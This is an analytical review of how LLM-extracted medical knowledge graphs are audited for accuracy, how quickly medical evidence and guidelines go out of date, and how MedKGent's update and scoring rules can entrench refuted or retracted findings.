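*MedKGent* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) used an LLM to extract about 8.9 million triples from medical abstracts published between 1975 and 2023. Two PhD-level annotators with expertise in medicine and computer science then independently compared 2,767 triples with the 1,000 abstracts they came from, and rated each triple correct, likely correct, likely incorrect or incorrect. Each annotator rated more than 86% of the triples correct or likely correct, both of which the team counted as valid.

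Sampling error is a minor concern with so many ratings. If the team picked the abstracts at random, the error would be about 1.3 percentage points either way for independent triples, or a little over 2 points if all the triples from an abstract were right or wrong together.

The team measured agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where p₀ is the share of triples on which two raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Chance agreement is high when most triples are valid. Two raters who each accepted a random 86% would agree on 0.86² + 0.14², or 76%, of the triples. To reach a kappa of 0.6, they would have to agree on about 90%. Zhang and colleagues calculated kappa for every pair among the two annotators and two LLM judges. Most values were above 0.6, which a common guideline calls "substantial" agreement, and the rest were slightly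 below.

Raters agree less about which triples are wrong than this suggests. If two raters each reject 14% of triples and their kappa is 0.6, they both reject about 9% of all triples, and each rejects another 5% that the other accepts. So they agree on only about half of the triples that either one considers wrong.

The ratings also measure only whether the LLM read the abstracts correctly. If an abstract reports that a drug works and later trials show that it doesn't, the triple still counts as valid. The annotators could not have judged missing facts either, because the sample came from abstracts that had produced at least one triple, and about two thirds of the 10 million abstracts produced none.

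The audit took place before merging, the step in which software combines repeated triples and an LLM chooses one relation when two conflict. Merging reduced the 8.9 million triples to about 3 million and could have changed the error rate considerably. If 14% of the extracted triples, about 1.25 million, were wrong and recurred as often as correct ones, about 14% of the final graph would be wrong too. But wrong triples may recur less often, because a particular misreading may happen only once and a correct finding may appear in dozens of abstracts. In the extreme case where every wrong triple was unique and survived merging, 42% of the final graph would be wrong. The real figure is probably far lower, but the team would have to sample the merged graph to measure it. Zhang and colleagues present the graph as a research resource and say that clinical use would require further evaluation led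 by clinicians.

### Two clinicians and 50 links

Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation*, came closer to testing medical truth by asking clinicians whether links were correct according to general clinical knowledge. Their graph connects diagnoses, drugs and procedures to help software predict a patient's next diagnoses from hospital records. The team searched the records for pairs of codes that were statistically associated. For each pair, an LLM chose a relation from a fixed list or abstained.

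Two clinicians from the University of Kansas Health System independently rated 50 of these links from 1 (wrong) to 5 (correct). The sample contained five links from each of the ten most common types of relation. The average rating was 4.84. "Treats", "risk factor for" and "post-procedure medication for" each averaged 5. "No significant relation", the label for pairs that the LLM classified as unrelated, had the lowest average, 4.40.

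The averages and standard deviations for each type imply that no link averaged below 4, so the result resembles the case of 50 triples without an error. However, the 6% limit doesn't apply to the whole graph, because the 50 links were not a random sample of it. Five links came from each of the ten types, although some types are far more common than others, and none came from the remaining types. There is also little evidence about any single type. Five correct "treats" links out of five are compatible with an error rate of 45%.

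The fixed list includes several relations for contraindications, but the clinicians didn't rate any of them because none was among the ten most common. They rated drug interactions, which averaged 4.90, and adverse drug reactions, which averaged 4.70. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues note that contraindications are sparse in the graph and that the audit was limited in scale. They don't report a kappa for the two clinicians.

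### Scores without expert ratings

*A multi-view validation framework for LLM-generated knowledge graphs of chronic kidney disease* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used three formulas to score triples that GPT-4 generated about patients' drugs, conditions and procedures.

The first formula measures whether a triple is plausible in meaning. PubMedBERT, a language model trained on medical text, converts the first concept, the relation and the second concept into embeddings h, r and t. The score depends on the distance

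d = ‖h + r − t‖²

A short distance is supposed to indicate a plausible triple. The idea comes from TransE, which trains embeddings so that h + r is close to t for the facts in a graph. PubMedBERT wasn't trained this way, so a short distance is weaker evidence here. Kumar and colleagues rescaled the distances to a range of 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.79. The rescaling they describe should produce scores across that whole range, but their published scores run only from 0.75 to 0.83, which they don't explain.

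The second formula compares the types of the two concepts. The software looks up each concept in a hierarchy of terms about kidney disease and collects its type and all the broader types above it. It then calculates the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of types the concepts share divided by the number of types that either one has:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the hierarchy doesn't contain a concept, the software compares embeddings instead. The average was 0.84, with individual scores from 0.30 to 0.98.

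This measure gives low scores to facts that connect different types of things, as many useful medical facts do. In a small invented hierarchy, metformin has the types "diabetes drug", "drug" and "medical concept", type 2 diabetes has "metabolic disease", "disease" and "medical concept", and ibuprofen has "painkiller", "drug" and "medical concept". The true triple "metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes" scores 0.2, because metformin and type 2 diabetes share one of their five distinct types. The nonsensical triple "metformin, treats, ibuprofen" scores 0.5, because the two drugs share two of four.

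The third formula, ResourceRank, measures how well connected a concept is in the hierarchy:

R(v) = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σ R(u) / out(u)

The sum covers every concept u that links to v, and out(u) is the number of links leaving u. A concept scores highly if other well-connected concepts link to it. After normalisation, the average was 0.94. Kumar and colleagues also check whether a plausible path in the hierarchy connects the two concepts in a triple.

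Neither the Jaccard formula nor ResourceRank includes the relation. If someone changed "treats" to "causes" in a true triple, both scores would stay the same. ResourceRank can be high for any claim about two familiar concepts, even a false one.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't separate current facts from outdated ones or detect contradictions. It also doesn't measure the strength of a relation or how much of the subject the graph covers. They had no expert ratings for comparison and say such ratings would be valuable. A score of 0.79 therefore doesn't mean 79% of the triples are correct, and the study provides no way to convert the scores into an error rate.

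### Language models as judges

Language models can read a triple along with its source. In the MedKGent study, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3 rated 83,438 triples from a random 1% of the abstracts that had yielded triples. GPT-4.1 judged 85.4% of them valid and DeepSeek-v3 judged 88.1% valid, close to the annotators' figures. On the 1,000 abstracts that the annotators had also rated, the models' precision, recall and F-score were all about 95%.

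These scores are inflated because most triples were valid. A judge that accepted everything would get an F-score of about 92%. If an LLM accepts 86% of the triples and an annotator disagrees with 5% of those acceptances, the disputed triples are about 4% of the total but nearly a third of the 14% that the annotator rejected. This reasoning assumes that the published scores treat "valid" as the positive result, which fits the kappa values of around 0.6. The LLMs therefore estimated overall accuracy well but probably missed many individual errors.

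Kang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-weighted knowledge framework with path-aware reasoning for personalized lifestyle management*, measured the effect of having a language model also correct the errors it finds. They used DeepSeek V3.2 to extract facts about diet, exercise, sleep and similar subjects from research abstracts as triples. GPT-5.2 then checked whether each triple had the right types of concepts and whether the abstract supported it. To test the process, three experts wrote out the 619 correct triples for 200 abstracts, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.871.

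DeepSeek produced 631 triples for these abstracts, of which 74 were wrong. It also missed 62 of the experts' triples. GPT-5.2 flagged 43 triples as errors, and the experts confirmed 32 of them. The automatic correction fixed 29 of the 32 but introduced errors into all 11 of the flagged triples that had been correct.

| | Before checking | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct triples | 557 | 575 |
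| Wrong triples | 74 | 56 |
| Precision | 88.2% | 91.1% |
| Recall | 90.0% | 92.9% |

The check improved the graph, but GPT-5.2 did not flag 42 of the original 74 errors. The correction step also introduced 11 of the 56 errors in the corrected graph. A human reviewer could have prevented those 11 by checking the 43 flagged triples before the correction step. Judging all 43 correctly would have raised precision to 93.3% while requiring the reviewer to read only 7% of the triples.

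Kang and colleagues also gave each triple a confidence score that rises with the number of supporting studies and the strength of their designs. After the automatic check, 16.1% of the triples with low scores were wrong, compared with 8.0% of those with medium scores and 5.6% (10 of 180) of those with high scores. Reviewers could use the scores to decide which triples to read first, but a high score does not guarantee that a triple is correct.

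Another approach is to let several models vote. Das, Atmakuri and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Knowledge Graph Construction and Evaluation with Multi-LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extracted facts from 40 cancer patients' reports with Gemini 2.0 Flash. They then had Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok 3, all now old models, assess the results. A triple was acceptable if at least two models validated it. Gemini was therefore assessing its own output, and a triple it endorsed needed only one vote from another model.

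Voting removes errors that only one model accepts. If each of three models independently accepted 30% of the wrong triples, at least two would accept about 22% of them. If all three made the same mistakes, 30% would still pass the vote. Das and colleagues found that the rates of correct triples for Gemini and Grok had a correlation of 0.88 across patients. They interpret this as agreement between the models, but it could also mean that both failed on the same difficult reports.

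The team's accuracy figures are hard to reconcile. In one comparison, 98 to 100% of triples are factually correct for Gemini, 94 to 96% for Grok and 85 to 92% for GPT-4o. In another, the share of correct attributes is 97.5%, 75.3% and 18.0% for the same models. In a separate assessment of the extraction, about 73% of attributes are correct. The team had no expert-approved set of triples for choosing between these figures, and they conclude that expert validation "remains essential".

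Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, found that accuracy estimates taken directly from LLMs could be off by up to 45%. These models worked from memory, without source documents, on general graphs as well as specialised ones. The team therefore gave the models a different job. Several LLMs vote on each triple, and software uses the votes to divide the graph's concepts into groups with similar predicted accuracy. People then rate a random sample from each group, and the overall estimate is

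accuracy = Σ (group's share of the graph × accuracy people found in the group)

If the LLMs predict poorly, the groups are less useful, and people have to rate more triples to reach the same precision. Poor predictions don't bias the estimate, because only people decide whether a sampled triple is correct. On real graphs, this method cut the cost of the ratings by 11 to 54% compared with either sampling without groups or grouping concepts by features such as their number of links.

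### Checking answers against a graph

Software can also use a graph as the standard for checking a language model's answers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) built one such system, FAITH, in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*. An LLM breaks an answer into claims, each written as a triple. FAITH matches the concepts in each claim to the Unified Medical Language System and finds the shortest path between them. A claim gets a high score if the relations on the path resemble the relation in the claim and the path avoids very general concepts. The answer's score is the average over its claims.

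Twenty UK clinicians rated answers to 16 medical questions, with at least two clinicians rating each answer and an inter-rater agreement (kappa) of 0.64. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with these ratings, accounting for about half of their variation. The correlation for BLEU-4, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference answer, was 0.081. In each answer they considered less than fully factual, the clinicians also marked the most inaccurate claim. FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59, and 83.6% of them were among its five lowest-scoring claims. FAITH could therefore direct a reviewer to a few suspect claims, but it often did not identify the worst one.

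These results don't validate the graph, because FAITH treats it as correct. If the graph contained the false triple "type 2 diabetes, causes, loss of appetite", FAITH would count the same error in an LLM's answer as supported. If the graph was outdated, FAITH could give a low score to an LLM that correctly described a new treatment. FAITH doesn't score claims whose concepts it can't match. Its performance declined when Zhou, Huang and colleagues deleted 20% of the graph's concepts or added 20% false links.

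### Rare errors behind a high average

The methods compare triples with different standards, so each can detect different errors.

| Method | Standard of comparison | Errors it can detect | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedKGent annotators | The source abstract | Misread or unsupported claims | False or outdated findings in the source, errors from merging |
| Two clinicians, 50 links | General clinical knowledge | False claims of common types | Errors in the types left out, facts the clinicians don't know |
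| Kidney disease formulas | Embeddings and a hierarchy of terms | Unusual or poorly connected concepts | Wrong relations, contradictions, outdated facts |
| GPT-5.2 verifier | The source abstract and permitted types | Some unsupported claims and wrong types | 42 of 74 errors in its test |
| Vote by three LLMs | The patient's report and the models' training | Errors that only one model accepts | Errors that the models share |
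| FAITH | An existing graph | LLM claims that conflict with the graph | Errors in the graph itself |

Most of these methods start from existing triples, so they can't find missing ones. Kang and colleagues could count 62 missed facts only because their experts had first written out the facts in the abstracts.

An average also gives every triple equal weight, although some errors are far more harmful than others. Suppose a graph has 10,000 triples, including 100 contraindications, half of which name the wrong drug. If everything else is correct, the graph is 99.5% accurate. A random sample of 50 triples would contain none of the errors 78% of the time, and the auditor would then report perfect accuracy. If the auditor instead checked ten randomly chosen contraindications, the chance of missing every error would be less than 0.1%.

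Sampling by relation type fails when the type itself is wrong. If software extracts a contraindication as "treats", the false triple is stored among thousands of correct treatments, so a sample of contraindications will not include it. To find it, an auditor could check whether the graph contains each contraindication on an outside list. This would also reveal contraindications that the software never extracted.

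## How fast medical knowledge goes out of date

An audit estimates how many triples are wrong when experts rate them, but some of the triples they accept will become wrong later. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example. In 2024 the European Association of Urology's guideline recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer, which starts in the lining of the urinary tract. The 2025 edition dropped the recommendation after the drug lost its US approval for that use. The triple "sacituzumab govitecan, treats, urothelial cancer" could have passed an expert's check in 2024 and been outdated a year later.

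### How long evidence stays current

Researchers measure the lifespan of medical evidence with survival analysis, a method they also use to study how long patients live. They follow a set of findings and record when each one goes out of date. The median survival is the time by which half the findings are out of date.

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) followed 100 systematic reviews, which combine the trials on a medical question. The reviews were published between 1995 and 2005 and evaluated a drug, device or procedure. A review counted as out of date when new evidence changed the statistical significance of a main result or changed the size of an effect by at least half. New information about harm also counted, as did new caveats that would affect clinical decisions. The median time before a review went out of date was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6).

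New evidence had made 23% of the reviews outdated within two years, 15% within one year, and 7% by the day they were published. This happens partly because researchers stop searching for trials well before they publish. A team that builds a graph from newly published reviews would therefore start with some outdated facts.

Guideline recommendations may last longer. Researchers compared 113 recommendations from four Spanish national guidelines with about four years of new research, and counted a recommendation as outdated if at least one new study could justify changing it. After one year, 92% were still valid, falling to 81% after three years and 78% after four. If that pace continued, half would be outdated after about 11 years. But the clinicians and methodologists who judged the new studies agreed little (kappa 0.1 to 0.2) on which ones were important enough.

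Advice on a new disease changes faster than ordinary guidelines. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, studied 1,182 recommendations from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England. The recommendations lasted a median of 739 days overall and 335 days for advice on drugs. An earlier analysis found a median of 60 months for NICE's ordinary guidelines. McFarlane and colleagues counted any withdrawal or update, even a repaired link, as the end of a recommendation. Their figures therefore measure how long the text stayed unchanged, which may differ from how long the advice was correct.

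The share of medical conclusions found to be outdated can vary several-fold with the definition of "outdated". Bashir, Surian and Dunn (2018), in *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, examined reviews that the research network Cochrane published in 2010. Of the 204 with an updated main analysis by mid-2017, 8 (4%) reported a changed conclusion. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, used a looser standard and a longer period. They sorted the conclusions of Cochrane reviews into "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", and found that 512 of 1,535 questions with repeated reviews (33%) had changed category at some point.

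The right definition of "out of date" for a graph depends on what its triples contain. If a graph stores only "drug A, treats, disease B", an editor can leave the triple alone when a new trial finds half the benefit that earlier trials did. The hepatology graph also stores the strength of each recommendation, so its editors would have to update the triple.

### Established practices that trials overturn

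In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) looked for medical reversals in 3,017 randomised trials published in three leading journals between 2003 and 2017. A medical reversal occurs when a randomised trial shows that a practice already in use is no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. Of the 3,017 trials, 1,644 tested an established practice, and 396 of those (24%) showed a reversal.

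The figure of a quarter may overstate how much of medical practice is wrong, because researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt and leading journals may prefer surprising results. The 396 reversals also can't be used to estimate how long a practice lasts before it is overturned, because the team didn't measure how long each had been in use. The share was lower in cancer journals, where *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices (13%) from 2009 to 2018.

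One reversal concerned thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the deep veins. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots developed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't. Adverse events occurred in 5% of patients with the stockings and 1% without them. Because the trial covered only patients who had recently had a stroke, an editor correcting a graph would need to add an exception for those patients rather than delete "compression stockings, prevents, deep vein thrombosis".

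### From a survival figure to a review schedule

A survival figure can help editors decide how often to review a graph. Suppose that facts go out of date at a constant rate r, and that every review finds and corrects all the outdated ones. Then a share e^(−rt) of the facts is still current t years after a review. Averaging over the T years between reviews gives

average outdated share = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

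If knowledge goes out of date at a constant rate r, then r equals ln 2 divided by the median survival time, so a median of 5.5 years gives a rate of about 0.126 a year. The table compares this with the much faster rate for NICE's Covid-19 drug advice. Its labour estimates use an illustrative figure of 15 minutes of expert time for each of the 17,000 diseases in PrimeKG.

| Time between reviews | Outdated, median survival 5.5 years | Outdated, median survival 335 days | Hours of work per year |
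|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3% | 17% | 8,500 |
| 1 year | 6% | 30% | 4,250 |
| 2 years | 12% | 48% | 2,125 |
| 3 years | 17% | 60% | 1,417 |
| 5 years | 26% | 74% | 850 |

Reviewing every disease in PrimeKG once a year, at 15 minutes each, would occupy more than two full-time experts, and 15 minutes is probably far too little. Checking the four Spanish guidelines took 43 people about 1,170 hours, or more than four hours for each of the 249 recommendations. They spent nearly half of that time screening 39,136 search results and matching them to recommendations. At four hours per disease, reviewing PrimeKG once would take 68,000 hours.

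The assumption that reviewers find every outdated fact is also unrealistic. If each review catches only a share d of them, the outdated share just before a review settles at

(1 − q) / (1 − (1 − d)q), where q = e^(−rT)

If yearly reviews catch half of the outdated facts, 21% of the graph's facts are outdated just before each review and about 11% just after. The average over the year is 16%, almost the same as with perfect reviews every three years. A hospital that doubled its reviewers' speed but made them less accurate could easily end up with a worse graph.

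Even a careful physician who checks a triple against the latest Cochrane review may be relying on a text that is several years old. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, found no updates for 64% of 8,477 reviews. Where updates existed, the median interval between them was 57 months. A review without an update isn't necessarily outdated, since there may be no important new evidence.

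The constant rate is a simplification too. In the 2007 study, cardiovascular reviews went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others. Many triples, such as "Addison's disease, causes, fatigue", will probably stay true for decades, while treatments change much faster. Editors who give both the same review interval will waste time on the stable facts and check the treatments too rarely. DiagLink's adjustable time limit applies to a whole disease, so editors can't set a shorter limit for treatments alone.

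### Reviewing when new evidence appears

Editors can avoid much of this waste by reviewing a fact when new evidence about it appears. Editors of living guidelines already work this way, searching continually for new research and updating individual recommendations without waiting to revise the whole guideline.

Australia's Stroke Foundation runs one of the longest-standing living guidelines, with nearly 300 recommendations on 88 topics and monthly searches for new studies. Turner, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *How frequently should "living" guidelines be updated?*, asked the guideline's experts to assess topics they had worked on. Of the 44 topics assessed, 40 had gained new studies since 2017, but recommendations had changed in only 8, rising to 16 by the time the paper appeared. Most new evidence therefore left the advice unchanged. The experts favoured monthly searches in only 3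 of their 57 assessments, and yearly searches in 17.

Continual searching can greatly shorten the time that outdated facts stay in a graph. In McFarlane and colleagues' study, NICE searched for new Covid-19 evidence every week and took an average of 29 days to publish an update after a trigger. If a graph's editors searched monthly and made corrections at that speed, a change would wait about 15 days for the next search and another 29 for the correction. If facts go out of date at a rate of 0.126 a year, about 1.5% of them would be outdated at any time, compared with 6% under yearly review. This again assumes that the searches catch every change.

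It is less certain that living guidelines save labour. Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues (2024), in *Is it possible to make ‘living’ guidelines?*, surveyed people who develop the stroke guideline. Of 41 respondents, 23 said the living process had increased their workload and four said it had decreased. Some developers also worried about long-term funding. Among the guideline's users, 69% of those who answered said they trusted it more than the older, static versions, but fewer than 1 in 100 people on the mailing list took part.

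Editors would save little work if each new finding made them review an entire disease. If a disease has ten facts that expire independently, each at a rate of 0.126 a year, the chance that at least one expires within a year is 1 − e^(−1.26), or 72%, so most diseases would still need a review every year. Editors save more work if they can go straight from a new study to the triples it affects, which requires provenance for each triple.

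Scheduled reviews can be combined with updates between them. The Australian publisher Therapeutic Guidelines (TG) reviews all its recommendations every four to six years and, according to TG's *Now blooming with living guidelines*, now updates individual ones between those reviews. NICE considers an update after events such as a drug's withdrawal from the market or a significant safety notice. Graph editors could watch for the same events, but they may have to find the resulting guideline changes themselves. Ghazal, Khabsa and colleagues (2026) found that few organisations specify how they highlight changes in an updated guideline (12%) or notify its users (5%).

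### Outdated advice from language models

In systems such as DiagLink, an LLM drafts the text that experts correct, so outdated advice it learned from old papers could enter the graph. Vladika and colleagues tested eight models, all now old, on the 512 questions whose Cochrane conclusions had changed. The models gave the outdated answer 32 to 41% of the time. Random guessing among the three possible answers would give it about 33% of the time, so these rates alone are weak evidence that the models remembered old research. The models' explanations are stronger evidence, because they often cited old reviews, many of them a decade old.

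In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) used 721 multiple-choice questions to distinguish recall of outdated advice from guessing. Each question offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time, the outdated advice 15.1% and the two other wrong answers 2.9% combined. If its errors were random, it would have chosen those two answers more often than the outdated advice, so it was probably recalling the old guidelines.

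The models' accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at their training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because older guidelines appear more often in the training text. If so, an LLM's draft could miss even changes made well before its cutoff. The models were even worse at recalling what a guideline had said in an earlier year, so editors could not rely on them to fill in the period for which a fact was valid.

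An LLM with web access can still miss relevant changes. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) asked two 2025 models to update a German-language guideline on a rare lymphoma two months before the official revision appeared. Experts identified 30 substantive changes in the revision and marked the models on how many they matched, with half marks for partial matches. OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored 40% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 37%. Some differences may reflect the committee's judgement, but others were errors. The OpenAI model cited 12 studies that don't exist, and both models presented drugs with US or Japanese approval as standard treatment in Germany.

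Language models do much better when they are given the new guideline. In *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, seven physicians judged GPT-4's advice on five hepatitis B cases for which the WHO had just changed its recommendations. GPT-4's advice agreed with the new guideline 51% of the time without the guideline and 91% of the time with it.

Language models can make subtle errors even when they are given updated evidence. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. For each revision, they gave the models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but included all of it in only 77.9%. Typical errors were a missing condition,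 the wrong group of patients or the wrong strength of recommendation. GPT-5 graded the answers. Two clinicians also rated 300 of them and were somewhat stricter than GPT-5 about what counted as complete. They found 144 answers incomplete and judged 61 of those clinically incorrect.

Zeng and colleagues also told a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prioritize the new evidence over the old advice. The share of its answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share that included the whole change stayed at about 59%.

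## How automatic updating adds and keeps errors

Software can process new papers every day without waiting for a reviewer or committee. This keeps a graph current only if new evidence can also weaken or remove old facts. MedKGent is a good example because Zhang and colleagues published its update rules in full. They ran the 10 million abstracts through the software in order of publication to simulate 49 years of daily updates.

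### From an abstract to a stored triple

Zhang and colleagues collected more than 20 million abstracts from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers, and kept only those of 100 to 300 words. The upper limit probably excluded many Cochrane reviews, whose abstracts are often longer. The software then handles each abstract as follows:

1. A tool called PubTator3 marks the genes, diseases, chemicals, genetic variants, species and cell lines in the text and gives each a standard code.
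2. An LLM (Qwen2.5-32B) links pairs of these concepts, choosing from 12 relations such as "treat", "cause", "prevent" and "associate".
3. The LLM does this 50 times for the same abstract, with some randomness in its answers. The share of runs that produce a triple, rounded down to a multiple of 0.05, becomes the triple's confidence score.
4. The software discards triples that score below 0.6 and stores the rest with the abstract's PubMed number and date.
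5. If the graph already contains the same triple, the software raises its score, adds the new paper to its sources and replaces its date with the newer one.
6. If the graph already links the two concepts by a different relation, an LLM chooses which relation to keep.

The initial score measures how consistently the LLM reads one abstract. It doesn't depend on the study's size or design. If the LLM misreads an abstract the same way in all 50 runs, the resulting false triple gets a score of 1. Many triples in the finished graph score about 0.95, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to repetition across papers. But a triple from a single abstract also scores 0.95 if the LLM extracts it in 48 or 49 of the 50 runs.

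The graph helps language models answer exam questions. On one set of US questions, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 59.9% to 68.3%, and it helped more than SemMedDB, an older database of facts that software extracted from PubMed. These tests don't measure how the graph handles a treatment that later trials overturned.

### How repeated claims come to look certain

When a triple recurs, MedKGent calculates its new score as

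s_new = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − s′)

where s is the stored score and s′ is the score from the new abstract. If s and s′ were the probabilities that each paper's claim is right, (1 − s)(1 − s′) would be the probability that both are wrong, provided their errors were independent. Three papers that each score 0.6 give 1 − 0.4³, or 0.936. Ten give 0.9999.

The score s can never fall, because multiplying 1 − s by a number between 0 and 1 can't make it larger. Once a triple's score reaches 1, it stays there whatever later papers report.

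Errors with a common cause, such as the misread "MS" in the earlier example, break the assumption of independence. In *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale*, Bachman, Gyori and Sorger (2023) measured the effect with INDRA, software that combines facts about genes and proteins from several text-reading programs. Two of the researchers checked extracted statements against the source papers. The table compares their results for one of these programs, Reach, with the accuracy expected if errors were independent, calculated from the 48% accuracy they found for statements with one mention.

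| Mentions by Reach | Expected if errors were independent | Found correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 57 of 119 (48%) |
| 2 | 73% | 26 of 41 (63%) |
| 3 | 86% | 25 of 36 (69%) |
| 5 | 96% | 26 of 36 (72%) |
| 8 | 99.5% | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| 10 | 99.9% | 20 of 24 (83%) |

Repetition helped much less than the independence assumption predicts. When no other program had extracted the statement, accuracy barely improved after the second mention. Another program, Sparser, wrongly extracted "MAOA binds MAOB" from ten papers. The papers reported a statistical association between the two, and Sparser recorded "association" as physical binding.

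Bachman and colleagues therefore separated random errors from systematic ones:

probability of error after k mentions = e_syst + (1 − e_syst) × e_randᵏ

Here e_syst is the systematic error rate and e_rand is the random error rate. More mentions shrink the random part towards zero but leave the systematic part unchanged. If a single mention is wrong 40% of the time and e_syst is 10%, three mentions give a confidence of 0.87, compared with 0.936 if all the error were random, and more mentions can't raise it above 0.9.

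Reach and Sparser are older programs, and a modern LLM probably makes fewer systematic errors. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether MedKGent's higher-scoring triples were more often correct, so the number of systematic errors it makes is unknown. They list calibration (making scores match actual accuracy) as future work.

Papers can also repeat a false finding that the LLM reads correctly. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, compared 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity with results from robotic experiments. Claims from a single paper matched the experiments 19% more often than chance would predict. Claims with about seven supporting papers did so 45.5% more often than chance, so repetition does count as evidence. But when a few researchers had written most of the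 papers on a widely supported claim, it was predicted to replicate about as rarely as a claim from one paper. In MedKGent, seven papers scored 0.6 each produce a combined score of 0.998, whether they come from one team or seven separate teams.

### When a trial refutes a treatment

An invented example shows how the rule affects an outdated treatment. Two small studies by the same team report that drug A helps patients with disease B. A review then describes both studies without adding data from new patients.

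| Year | Abstract | Score from the abstract | Stored score for "drug A, treat, disease B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Small study with no control group | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2004 | Second small study by the same team | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 2007 | Review of the two studies | 0.7 | 0.982 |

In 2012 a large randomised trial finds that the drug doesn't work. None of the 12 relations means "has no effect on", so the LLM can't record the result directly. It may extract nothing, in which case the triple keeps its score of 0.982.

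The LLM could also miss the word "not" and extract "treat" again. Bachman and colleagues found this kind of error in three older programs, which all recorded an interaction as a fact from a sentence saying that researchers had not found it. If the LLM made this error with a score of 0.6, the trial would raise the triple's score to 0.993. The graph would list the trial as a supporting source and change the triple's date to 2012, so the refuted treatment would look both better established and more recent.

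A third possibility is "associate", the relation for complex or unclear connections. The graph would then have two relations for the same pair, and an LLM would have to choose between "treat" (score 0.982, dated 2007) and "associate" (score perhaps 0.7, dated 2012). Zhang and colleagues say that the LLM considers the scores and dates. They don't mention it considering the number of patients or the study design, which would be a physician's basis for believing the trial.

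If the LLM keeps "treat", the graph contains no sign of the trial. If it chooses "associate", the software replaces the old relation, but the graph still doesn't state that the drug failed. Either way, the drug's status depends on the LLM's one choice, and the graph doesn't store the disagreement for a physician to see. This account follows from the published rules. Zhang and colleagues report no test of how well the LLM resolves conflicts, and their annotators rated triples before this step.

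### Lost doses and patient groups

Two relations between the same concepts can both be true for different patients. Beta blockers prolong life in many people with stable heart failure, but starting them during an acute episode can make the condition worse. MedKGent keeps only one relation per pair of concepts, so it can't store both facts.

The graph's six concept types also leave out doses, age groups, devices and procedures. It therefore could not include compression stockings, which a trial found ineffective after stroke, as either a recommendation or an exception.

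Danchev and colleagues found that only 41% of the drug effects in the robotic experiments held across different cell types, doses and durations. Published claims about those effects matched the experiments 60.4% of the time. For effects that depended on these conditions, the match was 52.2%, barely better than chance. The experiments used cells, so the percentages don't apply to treatments in patients, but they show that a claim stored without its conditions can be much less reliable.

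Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that abstracts may omit doses and subgroup results found in full papers, and they plan to add full papers. They warn that PubTator3's mistakes can carry over into the graph and that the LLM may produce plausible relations that have little support. They say the graph is no substitute for clinical evidence or for testing with patients. Before clinical use, they would have to match its concepts to hospital terminologies such as SNOMED CT and RxNorm.

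### Papers that journals retract

After a journal retracts a paper, usually because of error or misconduct, facts from the paper can remain in a graph. Saini and Saxena (2022), in *Predatory Medicine*, searched a 2018 version of SemMedDB for the label "Retracted:" and found 398 stored facts. The true number of facts from retracted papers is probably higher, because sentences that the software processed before a retraction would not contain the label. Saini and Saxena didn't test whether these facts reached users.

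Saini and Saxena traced papers from predatory journals, which charge authors to publish and do little or no peer review. Such papers supplied 0.26% of the facts in SemMedDB and appeared in the output of mediKanren, a tool that searches for new uses of existing drugs. The share can be much higher for a single fact. In CancerMine, a database of genes involved in cancer, 33 of the 164 source entries for MYCN as a driver of neuroblastoma came from predatory journals. That link is well established, so a fact from a predatory journal can still be true. Saini and Saxena identified the papers from lists of suspect journals and did not check their findings. But under a rule like MedKGent's, every such paper would raise a fact's score.

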